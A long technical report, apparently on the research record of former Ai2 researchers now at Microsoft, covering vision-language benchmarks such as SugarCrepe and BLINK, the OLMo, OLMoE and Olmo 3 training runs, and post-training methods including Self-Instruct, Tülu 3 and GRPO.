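Models also have to understand how the parts of a description combine, an ability researchers call compositionality. "A girl in white facing a man in black" uses the same words as "a girl in black facing a man in white" but describes a different scene. The usual test gives a model one image and several captions, only one of which is correct. Many tested models are versions of CLIP, a network from OpenAI that scores how well a caption fits an image.

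*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could pass the existing tests without seeing the image. The wrong captions in those tests came from rules that replaced or moved words, which produced phrases such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". Hsieh's group gave only the captions to a grammar checker and to Vera, a model that rates how plausible a statement is. These programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. One of the flawed tests was CREPE, which Krishna had co-written the year before, and Hajishirzi was the last author on the Vera paper.

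For the new test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and plausible. People then removed any that still fit the image, as can happen when "child" is changed to "girl".

The last step removed whatever clues the blind programs could still use. For each example, the group calculated

g₁ = Vera(right caption) − Vera(wrong caption)

and the same difference, g₂, for the grammar checker. They placed the examples on a grid according to g₁ and g₂, paired each square with the one opposite it across the centre, and deleted examples at random from the fuller square until the two matched. Afterwards the right caption was the less plausible one as often as the more plausible one, and both blind programs scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

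SugarCrepe has 7,512 examples of seven types. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. Its middle columns give results for the smallest and largest of four CLIP models from DataComp, a project on choosing web data for training.

| Change in the wrong caption | People | 13 million image-text pairs | 13 billion pairs | Best of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 100 | 56.9 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
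| Replace an attribute | 99 | 56.9 | 84.5 | 88.1 |
| Replace a relationship | 97 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Swap two objects | 99 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Swap two attributes | 100 | 50.0 | 66.8 | 74.9 |
| Add an object | 99 | 53.9 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Add an attribute | 99 | 60.6 | 85.0 | 86.1 |

Other researchers had tried to teach compositionality by training CLIP on incorrect captions generated by rules. For captions with replaced words, this training raised accuracy on an old-style test from 77.1% to 94.5%, almost the human score, but on SugarCrepe only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the apparent progress came from learning to spot badly made captions. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) still describes the gains from such training as modest and inconsistent.

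Recent average scores on SugarCrepe are in the eighties. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) raised a vision-language model's score from 73.7% to 84.9% by giving it an extra signal. In *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), six image-text models averaged 81.4%, and 86.6% when they could also use other people's captions of the same image. A text-only model scored 44.4% on SugarCrepe but over 97% on part of ARO, one of the older tests, so SugarCrepe's fix for guessing from the text alone has held up.

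But SugarCrepe also has a shortcut. Adding an object or attribute makes the wrong caption longer, and *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports that always choosing the shorter caption scores above 98% on both types of question. These make up more than a third of the test, so a model's average score can overstate its understanding. Its scores on the swap questions are better evidence.

### What people see at a glance

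SugarCrepe tests little about depth or shape, which captions rarely describe. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer in seconds. One question is which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. Another is which of four points in a second photograph shows the same spot as a point marked in the first. Krishna was one of two senior authors who advised the project equally, and Noah Smith was also an author.

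People averaged 95.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 51.3%. Google's Gemini Pro scored 45.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 44.1%. Random guessing would give 38.1%.

To find out whether the questions really needed vision, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V write a detailed description of each image and gave only that text to GPT-4. On MMBench, a popular test of vision-language models, this blind arrangement beat GPT-4V itself by 5.7 points. On BLINK it did no better than chance. They also ran specialist vision programs on six of the tasks:

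| Task | Guessing | People | GPT-4V | Specialist program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two photographs | 25.0 | 99.6 | 33.7 | 96.5 |
| Judge which point is closer | 50.0 | 99.6 | 59.7 | 97.6 |
| Tell which way the camera moved | 50.0 | 92.1 | 55.6 | 90.2 |
| Match similar parts of two objects | 25.0 | 94.6 | 28.8 | 71.2 |
| Compare the surface colour of two points | 33.3 | 99.6 | 38.8 | 77.6 |
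| Pick the real photograph among fakes | 25.0 | 100.0 | 34.1 | 68.9 |

The specialists' scores show that software could already extract much of this information from the images, so the fault lay in the general models. Part of the fault was narrow, though, since 20% of a sample of 140 GPT-4V errors came from misjudging where the circles marking the points were.

Models have improved a lot since then. Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4 in January 2026, about 8 points below the human score. Scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. The same page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73.7 and GPT-5 at 66.5, whereas Wizwand's *General Multimodal Understanding on BLINK* lists them at 59.1 and 57.9.

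Models still have weak spots on newer tests. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder test of the same kind, concluded that models often don't look past what is obvious in an image. On PerceptionBench, a different collection used in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% on relationships between objects but only 55.5% on depth.

### Rooms and objects for agents

Farhadi contributed material for agents, programs that act in an environment. A robot learning by trial and error may need thousands of attempts, which takes too long with a real machine and can damage it or the room. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes 120 simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms built in a video-game engine. An agent sends a command such as "open the microwave" and receives a new picture of the room and the current state of its objects. The command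 fails if the microwave is out of reach. The simulator could run 240 actions a second on one computer, and some navigation skills learned in it carried over to real robots after further training.

Artists had modelled everything in AI2-THOR by hand, which limited its variety. For *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) gathered 818,000 three-dimensional models that artists had posted on the website Sketchfab. ShapeNet, an earlier collection, had 51,000. By putting Objaverse furniture and household goods in simulated houses, they could train agents to find objects from about 1,100 categories, compared with 108 in AI2-THOR's own library.

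### Hand labels after web-scale data

*Objaverse* also states the case against hand labelling well. In its introduction, Deitke and colleagues credit the great advances in language and image models to "moving from manually curated datasets to harnessing the power of the web". CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, about 3,700 for every image in Visual Genome, and none of them needed hand-drawn boxes.

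Between the two DataComp columns in SugarCrepe's results, the data grew a thousandfold and the model nearly tripled in size. Accuracy on replaced objects rose by 39 points, almost to the human level, but accuracy on swapped objects rose by only 14 points and stayed 34 points below the human level. Web captions usually name the things in a picture, and a model can often match such a caption to its picture without working out who is doing what to whom. Adding more web captions therefore seems a slow way to teach relationships.

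Objaverse still needed people to label objects. *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects* (2023) calls the labels that came with the uploads "inconsistent and unreliable", and checks its own automatic labels against the subset of about 44,000 objects whose categories people had verified. Krishna's group at Ai2 later returned to collecting human descriptions on a large scale for PixMo, the training data for Molmo.

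None of this shows that training on a hand-made collection gives a model general ability. Visual Genome is good evidence of what people notice in a photograph and how they describe it, but weaker evidence about anything they leave out, since a missing label may only mean that nobody mentioned it. Lu's program did much worse on relationships it had not seen, and the CLIP models trained on rule-made captions improved mostly on captions of the same kind. We also can't tell from Gemini 3 Pro's high BLINK score alone how much of the improvement came from labelled data.

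People wrote the descriptions for Visual Genome in 2016, but for SugarCrepe in 2023 a language model wrote the wrong captions and people checked them. At Microsoft, Krishna seems more likely to commission selected human data and tests that are hard to cheat on than another dataset like Visual Genome.

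## Language models trained in the open from start to finish

Hajishirzi co-led the OLMo language models at Ai2, and their record is fuller than a paper on a detector or an image collection can be. The models are fully open, and Ai2 published snapshots saved during training, so outsiders can inspect a whole run and, with enough computers, repeat it. The record includes what went wrong and how the team fixed it. Ai2 announced the project in May 2023, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) recounts, and released the first models in February 2024, OLMo 2 that November and Olmo 3 in November 2025.

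Hajishirzi is the last author on the papers about all three and on the one about OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Farhadi is an author on the OLMoE paper and the later ones, and Krishna is not an author on any of them. The first four names on the OLMo 2 paper are Walsh, Soldaini, Groeneveld and Lo, who all moved to Microsoft.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ operations) |
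|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion, 1.3 billion active | 5.1 trillion | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4.05 trillion | 1.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6.6 trillion | 13 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | about 11 |

### The first OLMo

Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo on text from Dolma, an Ai2 collection of 2.7 trillion tokens. About 82% of Dolma is web pages and 13% is code. The rest is Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. To build Dolma, Ai2 filtered documents by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, and mixed the sources.

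The team trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on a cluster of AMD chips and another on a cluster of Nvidia chips. After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions scored almost the same, so the result did not depend on one supplier's hardware.

OLMo 7B averaged 69.3 on eight multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science, compared with 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 70.3 for Falcon-7B. It did much worse on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, scoring 28.3 when guessing would score 25. Changes to the data and training soon raised its MMLU score to 52.

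The release included more than 500 snapshots and the tools to reconstruct which text the model saw at each step. It did not include extensive logs of runs that diverged or failed to learn, an omission Groeneveld and colleagues attributed to limited space. Outsiders could therefore study a successful run closely but learned less about how many failed runs came before it.

### How OLMoE picks its experts

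Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, replaced each feed-forward block of an ordinary Transformer with 64 smaller blocks, the experts. A small extra layer, the router, gives each expert a probability for the current token. Only the eight likeliest experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the eight experts with the highest pᵢ(x).

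Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, pᵢ(x) is the router's probability for expert i, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. In a small example with four experts, two of them active, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the layer would output 0.5 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₂(x).

A router left to itself tends to send everything to a few experts. In a test without any correction, every token in the first layer went to a single expert at first. A second expert later took some of the tokens, while the other experts took up memory and did almost nothing. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

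N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ its share of the router's probability. With 64 experts and one active at a time, the penalty is 1 if the load is even and 64 if one expert gets everything. OLMoE's training program multiplied it by 0.01, enough to spread the tokens without drowning out the main task.

Muennighoff and colleagues settled most of the design through ablations:

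| Design question | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or an ordinary network with equal active parameters? | Experts needed a third of the tokens and half the time | Experts |
| A few large experts or many small ones? | 32 beat 8 by about 10% on two tests; 64 added 1 to 2% | 64, with 8 active |
| One expert that processes every token? | Slightly worse | None |
| A fixed number of experts per token, or of tokens per expert? | The first scored higher; the second ran 20% faster | Experts per token |
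| Start from a trained ordinary model? | A model trained from scratch caught up after 500 billion tokens | From scratch |

The first comparison justified the project, although the gain in time was smaller than the gain in tokens because the chips had to hold about 7 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion. This slowed training from 37,500 to 23,600 tokens per second per chip. Small experts probably help because the model can combine them in more ways. Choosing 8 of 64 experts gives 4.4 billion combinations per layer, compared with 8 when choosing 1 of 8.

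The choice in the last row depends on how many more tokens a team can train on. The ordinary model had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and its head start lasted for only another 500 billion, or 25% of that amount. An earlier study had found that a head start could last for 120%. Ai2 planned to train for 5 trillion tokens, so the lead was too short to be useful. A team that could train on only 200 billion more tokens should have started from the ordinary model.

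OLMoE scored 54.1 on MMLU, against 38.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about as many active parameters. Much of that lead probably came from its training text. DCLM-1B, an ordinary model trained on much the same web pages, scored 48.5, and the filters used to select those pages were chosen partly by MMLU scores. OLMoE about matched the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B with less than half the training compute. It trailed a Qwen model with 2.7 billion active parameters, which scored 62.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 66.9.

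### Repairs to an unstable run

The April 2024 version of OLMo had a fault that would have stopped larger runs. Its loss sometimes spiked, and the gradient, the set of corrections that training computes for the weights, grew slowly throughout the run. Larger models had more of these spikes. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000.

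Some spikes came from the text. Batches that caused them often contained long repetitions, so the team removed every document in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens occurred 32 or more times in a row. Repetition didn't always cause a spike, since the same passage could cause one in a large model but not in a small one, or in one data order but not in another.

The largest measured improvement came from the starting weights. OLMo had given later layers smaller random weights, and OLMo 2 drew all of them from one distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. To compare the two schemes, the team calculated how much a signal grows on its way through the network:

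λ = (1 / number of layers) · log(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖),

where ‖v‖ is the signal's size at the first layer and ‖v′‖ its size at the last. Even a λ of 0.1 would make the signal about 25 times larger after 32 layers, so λ should stay near zero, and the new scheme brought it closer. In a test designed to provoke spikes, the gradient's spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03.

Two other changes gave good results only when used together. One rescales the output of each block instead of its input, and the other rescales the numbers that the attention mechanism uses to weight earlier tokens. The pair lowered the spike score from 0.108 to 0.069.

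Even a routine software choice could mean repeating some of the training. OLMo 2 adds a small penalty that keeps the model's final outputs from growing too large, and two programs for calculating it gave the same penalty but different corrections to the weights. Walsh and colleagues saw no harm to the model's scores, but they still went back to the point where the two had diverged and trained again from there.

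### Mid-training and the microanneal

During mid-training, the OLMo 2 team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the model, steadily to zero. Mid-training raised the 7B model's average score on ten tests from 53.0 to 62.9, above what the 13B model had scored before its own mid-training. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the 7B model's score rose from 24.1 to 67.5.

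Lowering the learning rate improves a model whatever data it is trained on, so the team also ran the same schedule on ordinary pre-training text. The table gives results for the 7B model, with 50 billion tokens in each run. The last column gives results on 200 GSM8K questions that the team set aside for making decisions.

| Training | Multiple-choice tests | Written-answer tests | School mathematics |
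|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Plus ordinary text | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Plus selected web text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

Over 70% of the multiple-choice gain came without special data, but nearly all of the gain in written answers and mathematics depended on it.

The team looked for good mathematics data by running microanneals, which are miniature versions of mid-training. In each one, they mixed a single data source with about as much web text, trained a finished 7B model on the mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero, and checked the scores. Nineteen microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, or about 3% of the compute that went into the 7B model.

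One microanneal tested TinyGSM, a collection of synthetic school problems with answers written as computer code. Training on it lowered the model's score from 28.5 to 25.0. After another language model rewrote the answers as ordinary explanations, the same problems raised the score to 65.5, so the form of the answers made the difference.

Smaller differences are less reliable. With 200 questions and a score around 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 points. That is small enough to trust a gap of 40 points, but not the 2.5-point gain from using two copies of the mathematics data instead of one (66.0 against 63.5).

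The gains were also narrow. Much of the new material imitated GSM8K, and some of it consisted of GSM8K training problems with the numbers changed. In a later Ai2 comparison, OLMo 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K by 67.1 to 56.4, but the two were nearly level on MATH, a set of competition problems, at 19.1 and 19.2. Microanneals work well for finding data that raises a chosen score, but a team can't use them to judge whether it chose the right score.

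### From 253 billion web pages to Olmo 3

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion pages and kept fewer than 4% of them:

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
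| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cut repeated passages within and between pages | 9.7 billion |

A program can find exact copies by turning each page into a short code and comparing the codes. Near-copies, such as a news story under two different headers, need another method, MinHash. It treats a page as a set of short text fragments and measures how similar two pages are by

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

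the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two pages that share 90 of 100 fragments have a similarity of 0.9. Comparing billions of pages with one another directly would take far too long, so MinHash scrambles the fragments into numbers and keeps the smallest. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity. By repeating this with different scramblings, the program finds likely copies, which it can then compare in full.

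The team next sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and put some repetition back. In one example, they dropped the worst 40% of pages and used the best 5% seven times. They trained their quality classifier with chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit as good examples, and general web pages as bad ones. "Quality" therefore means roughly how much a page resembles a helpful answer, which suits a chatbot but may undervalue other good writing.

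Web pages make up 76% of the final pre-training mixture, and another 14% comes from scientific PDFs. The team converted the PDFs to text with olmOCR, a tool that Poznanski, now at Microsoft, developed with colleagues. The team also used long documents from the PDFs in a last stage that increased how much text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens.

For mid-training, the Olmo 3 team made microanneals a fairer test of each data source by comparing each one with an equally long run on web text alone. The team ran 80 microanneals on 25 mathematics sources and included five of those sources in the mixture. It then tested the most promising sources together in full trial runs of 100 billion tokens, because sources that help separately can interfere with each other. A model trained on a mixture heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored higher in mathematics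 than one trained on the final mixture (60.8 against 57.3), but lower on non-science multiple-choice questions (69.6 against 77.4).

The team labels almost 58% of the mid-training tokens as synthetic. The models that generated them include OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3. A developer that wanted to avoid distilling competitors' models could keep the microanneal but would have to replace much of this mixture.

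### Where Olmo 3 trailed

Ai2 compared the 32B model, before post-training, with fully open models and with open-weight models, whose makers released the weights but not the training data. Marin is the fully open model in the table. The team did not look at the last test before release.

| Test group | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
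| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Other multiple choice | 85.6 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Generative question answering | 79.8 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 |
| MMLU Pro, held out | 49.7 | 48.1 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 50.4 |

Olmo 3 was well ahead of Marin in mathematics and code and about level elsewhere. It trailed the open-weight models of its size in everything except generative question answering, and the gap was widest on science and on the held-out exam.

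Even Olmo 3's one lead is doubtful. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 74.1 and Gemma scored 12.4. On multiple-choice questions of the same kind, Olmo 3 scored 96.4 and Gemma scored 95.8. Gemma could evidently answer questions about the passages but did not answer CoQA in the expected form. Olmo 3 had been trained on synthetic questions modelled on tests like CoQA.

We learn more about the team by comparing Olmo 3 with its predecessor. Olmo 3 32B used somewhat less compute than OLMo 2 32B, yet it scored 61.9 in mathematics, up from 53.9, and 39.7 in code, up from 20.5. Its score on science questions fell slightly, from 75.3 to 74.5. The network had hardly changed, so the gains in mathematics and code, the areas the team had set out to improve, most likely came from the data.

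After post-training, the reasoning version of the 32B model performed nearly as well as Qwen 3 32B, which had trained on about six times as many tokens.

Olmo Hybrid, Ai2's base model of March 2026, replaces part of the attention mechanism with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. It scored 55.1 in mathematics and 32.4 in code, against 54.6 and 30.9 for Olmo 3 7B with the same compute, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Qwen 3 8B, with nearly seven times the compute, scored 67.2 and 46.2. The small research agent that Ai2 released in December is little evidence of whether the remaining staff could train another large base model.

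### Small budgets and small models

GeekWire wrote that Ai2 had "punched well above its weight" in efficient open models. The best evidence for that is Olmo 3's training cost. The 32B run took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of pre-training to the evaluation of the first reasoning model, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. OLMo 2 7B, trained with a quarter of the compute used for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 62.9 on ten tests, against 61.8 for the Llama model.

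But the $2.75 million covers only the use of a finished training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues had developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the figure excludes those experiments, staff and data collection. When Ai2 trained OLMo 2, it had two clusters with a total of 2,304 H100s. At the same $2 an hour per H100, running both for a year would cost about $40 million. Many university groups could not have paid that, though it is a small sum for a large company.

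Ai2 was not the only efficient developer. In *Olmo Hybrid*'s comparison, Kimi Linear, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, scored 68.5 in mathematics and 30.3 in code using 1.0 × 10²³ training operations. Olmo 3 7B used 2.6 times as much compute and scored 14 points lower in mathematics and about the same in code. Overall, Ai2 got very good results for a fully open developer, and roughly competitive ones for the compute it used.

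The runs were also far smaller than those behind the leading models. Even Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about six times the compute of Olmo 3 32B. Among open projects, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a flagship with 375 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as Olmo 3 32B. In mid-training alone, the run restarted 30 times from the latest snapshot and three times from an earlier one. During pre-training, one return to an earlier snapshot discarded 4,217 steps.

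Ai2 did show that its recipe could survive a modest increase in size, since the step from 7 to 32 billion parameters went quickly. But the benefit of mid-training shrank as the OLMo 2 models grew:

| OLMo 2 model | Gain in average score | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11.8 | 40.5 |
| 7B | 9.9 | 43.4 |
| 13B | 9.4 | 37.8 |
| 32B | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve, so their smaller gains don't mean that mid-training stops working. But Microsoft shouldn't expect similar data to raise a much larger model's score by 40 points. The procedure for choosing data seems more likely to carry over than the size of the gains.

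Short training runs can mislead, even at Ai2's scale. In one OLMoE test, two ways of setting the starting weights looked alike until about 450 billion tokens, when one run began to diverge. In an OLMo 2 test, a higher learning rate did better for more than 200 billion tokens before a lower one overtook it.

### Repeating a run

Outsiders have used the published record to retrain OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in its family. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the model's mid-training that started from Ai2's own snapshot, used the published settings and data order, and ran for 23,852 updates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a retrained version with experiments built into its training. Its loss and gradient closely followed those of Ai2's original.

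These reruns are good evidence that the documentation is accurate and complete enough to use. But they were done at the 1-billion-parameter scale, so they don't test whether another team could repeat the 32B run from the same documents.

Ai2 searched its own mid-training sources for leaked test questions and found complete test sets. When it removed them, some scores fell, but the GSM8K score rose. Nobody outside Alibaba or Google can search Qwen's or Gemma's training data this way, so we can't tell how much leaked questions affect their comparison with Olmo 3.

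Most of Ai2's ablations are small, so we often can't tell which ingredients mattered in the finished models. We also can't tell from a single model how much of its performance was luck. Ai2 ran the mid-training of Olmo 3 32B twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights. The averaged model beat the first run by 2.9 points in mathematics and the second by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points through chance alone, the same as Gemma 3's lead over Olmo 3 in mathematics.

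The case that Microsoft gained a working method rests on four generations of models, in which the same people repeatedly found and fixed faults. All six former colleagues GeekWire named in May were core contributors to Olmo 3. They know how to test a data source with little compute and keep a training run going on a thousand chips. Their published runs don't show how well they would manage one many times larger.

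## Experiments in teaching models to follow instructions and reason

Post-training is the only kind of technical work that Microsoft has said the former Ai2 staff will do, and Hajishirzi's group has published on it since at least 2022. GeekWire has not named any of Tülu 3's first seven authors, all core contributors, among the people at Microsoft, so the experiments are mainly a guide to what Hajishirzi will want to try there.

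### Instructions written by the model

In 2022, teaching a model to follow instructions usually meant paying people to write thousands of examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the model write most of them. Hajishirzi is the paper's last author. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and, in the version they used, no post-training. The method is a loop:

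1. The researchers wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example.
2. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the collection, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 added new ones.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction.
4. The program discarded near-copies and unusable tasks, added the rest to the collection and went back to step 2.

The program checked for near-copies with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in the same order. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against every earlier one. When GPT-3 wrote examples for a task on detecting grammar errors, nearly all its sentences were grammatically correct. For classification tasks like this one, the program therefore made GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write a sentence to fit.

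The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were right and 54% of the examples had no faults.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this material anyway. On 119 language tasks it had not seen, its ROUGE-L score against the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written examples and private user data, scored 40.8.

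Much of the gain probably came from the model learning what an answer looks like. Before the training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when an answer was complete. A model can learn to stop from an example whose answer is wrong, which would explain why the faulty data worked so well. It would also explain why people's ratings of the model hardly improved after the first 16,000 instructions.

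Better answers helped more. When the team kept the instructions but replaced the answers with ones from a newer InstructGPT, the trained model did 10% better. This was ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation, and others soon did the same. Stanford's Alpaca model combined the Self-Instruct loop with answers from an OpenAI model, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes.

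### Tülu 3: examples and preferences

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. The first was supervised training on examples, using 939,344 prompts from public collections, real chatbot users and language models. To get varied synthetic problems, the team prompted GPT-4o with descriptions of about 250,000 imaginary people and asked for a problem to suit each one.

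The team built a separate data mixture for each skill, to see how high each score could go, and then combined them. It also removed one kind of data at a time from the finished mixture. In the table below, IFEval tests 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". The next column shows scores on a test that Lambert and colleagues wrote with 52 other such instructions. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the safety score is higher when a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

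| Data removed from the 8B model's examples | IFEval | New kinds of instruction | GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.6 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Problems written for imaginary people | 53.6 | 18.0 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 70.6 | 18.3 | 64.1 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 71.0 | 17.6 | 76.9 | 74.7 |

Safety data raised the safety score by 18 points and barely affected the other scores, so a team can work on safety separately. The imaginary people's problems included nearly 30,000 instructions of the same 25 kinds that IFEval tests. This data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve results on new kinds of instruction.

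The base model also mattered a great deal. With the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on the MATH competition problems and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4.

Preference training came next. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following the instruction. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, y₊, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one, y₋. Training then minimised a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

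−log σ( (β / |y₊|) · log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − (β / |y₋|) · log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ).

π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. |y| is the answer's length in tokens, β was 5, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 100-token chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of a 50-token rejected answer by 2.5. The bracket becomes 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.39. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from counting for more only because it has more tokens.

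DPO also took less computing time than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In a comparison, DPO took about four hours on one machine, while PPO took 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower. The team had not tuned PPO much, so the comparison is stronger evidence of a difference in computing time than in quality. Using more prompts improved the results, but adding new pairs of answers to the same prompts did not.

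### Tülu 3: verifiable rewards

In the third stage a program replaced the judge. It gave each answer y to a prompt x the reward

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

and training maximised the average of v minus β · KL, where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. Without this penalty, a model can lose other skills while it learns to collect rewards. When the team lowered β, the model moved further and its average score usually fell.

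Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics and half were checkable instructions. The team also tried adding scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a judge would prefer, but the results were noisier than with the program's check alone.

The next table gives scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. The 405B average covers a slightly different set of tests.

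| Model and test | Supervised examples | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
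| 405B, average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

Preference training improved the two smaller models much more than training with verifiable rewards, the method Tülu 3 became known for. Even the 8B model's small gains from verifiable rewards are slightly overstated, because the team used MATH and IFEval scores to choose which snapshot to release. The 405B run is more impressive. Training on only MATH problems for 75 steps raised the MATH score by 7.4 points, and the score was still rising when the team ran out of computing time.

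Tülu 3 beat Meta's post-training of the same base models on the tests that Lambert and colleagues used during development, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. On tests they had set aside, Meta's versions led by 36.4 to 34.2 and 51.3 to 47.2. The team concluded that Tülu 3 generalised well, which seems generous, although Meta may have used some of the set-aside tests in its own development. Each stage of Tülu 3's training did maintain or raise the average score on those tests.

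### From rewards to advantages

PPO needs a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. Training then makes answers that beat the estimate more likely. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so running it takes a lot of computing power. For the 405B run, Lambert and colleagues used a value model of only 8 billion parameters and suggested that later work try group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

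GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. For each question it samples a group of answers from the model and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

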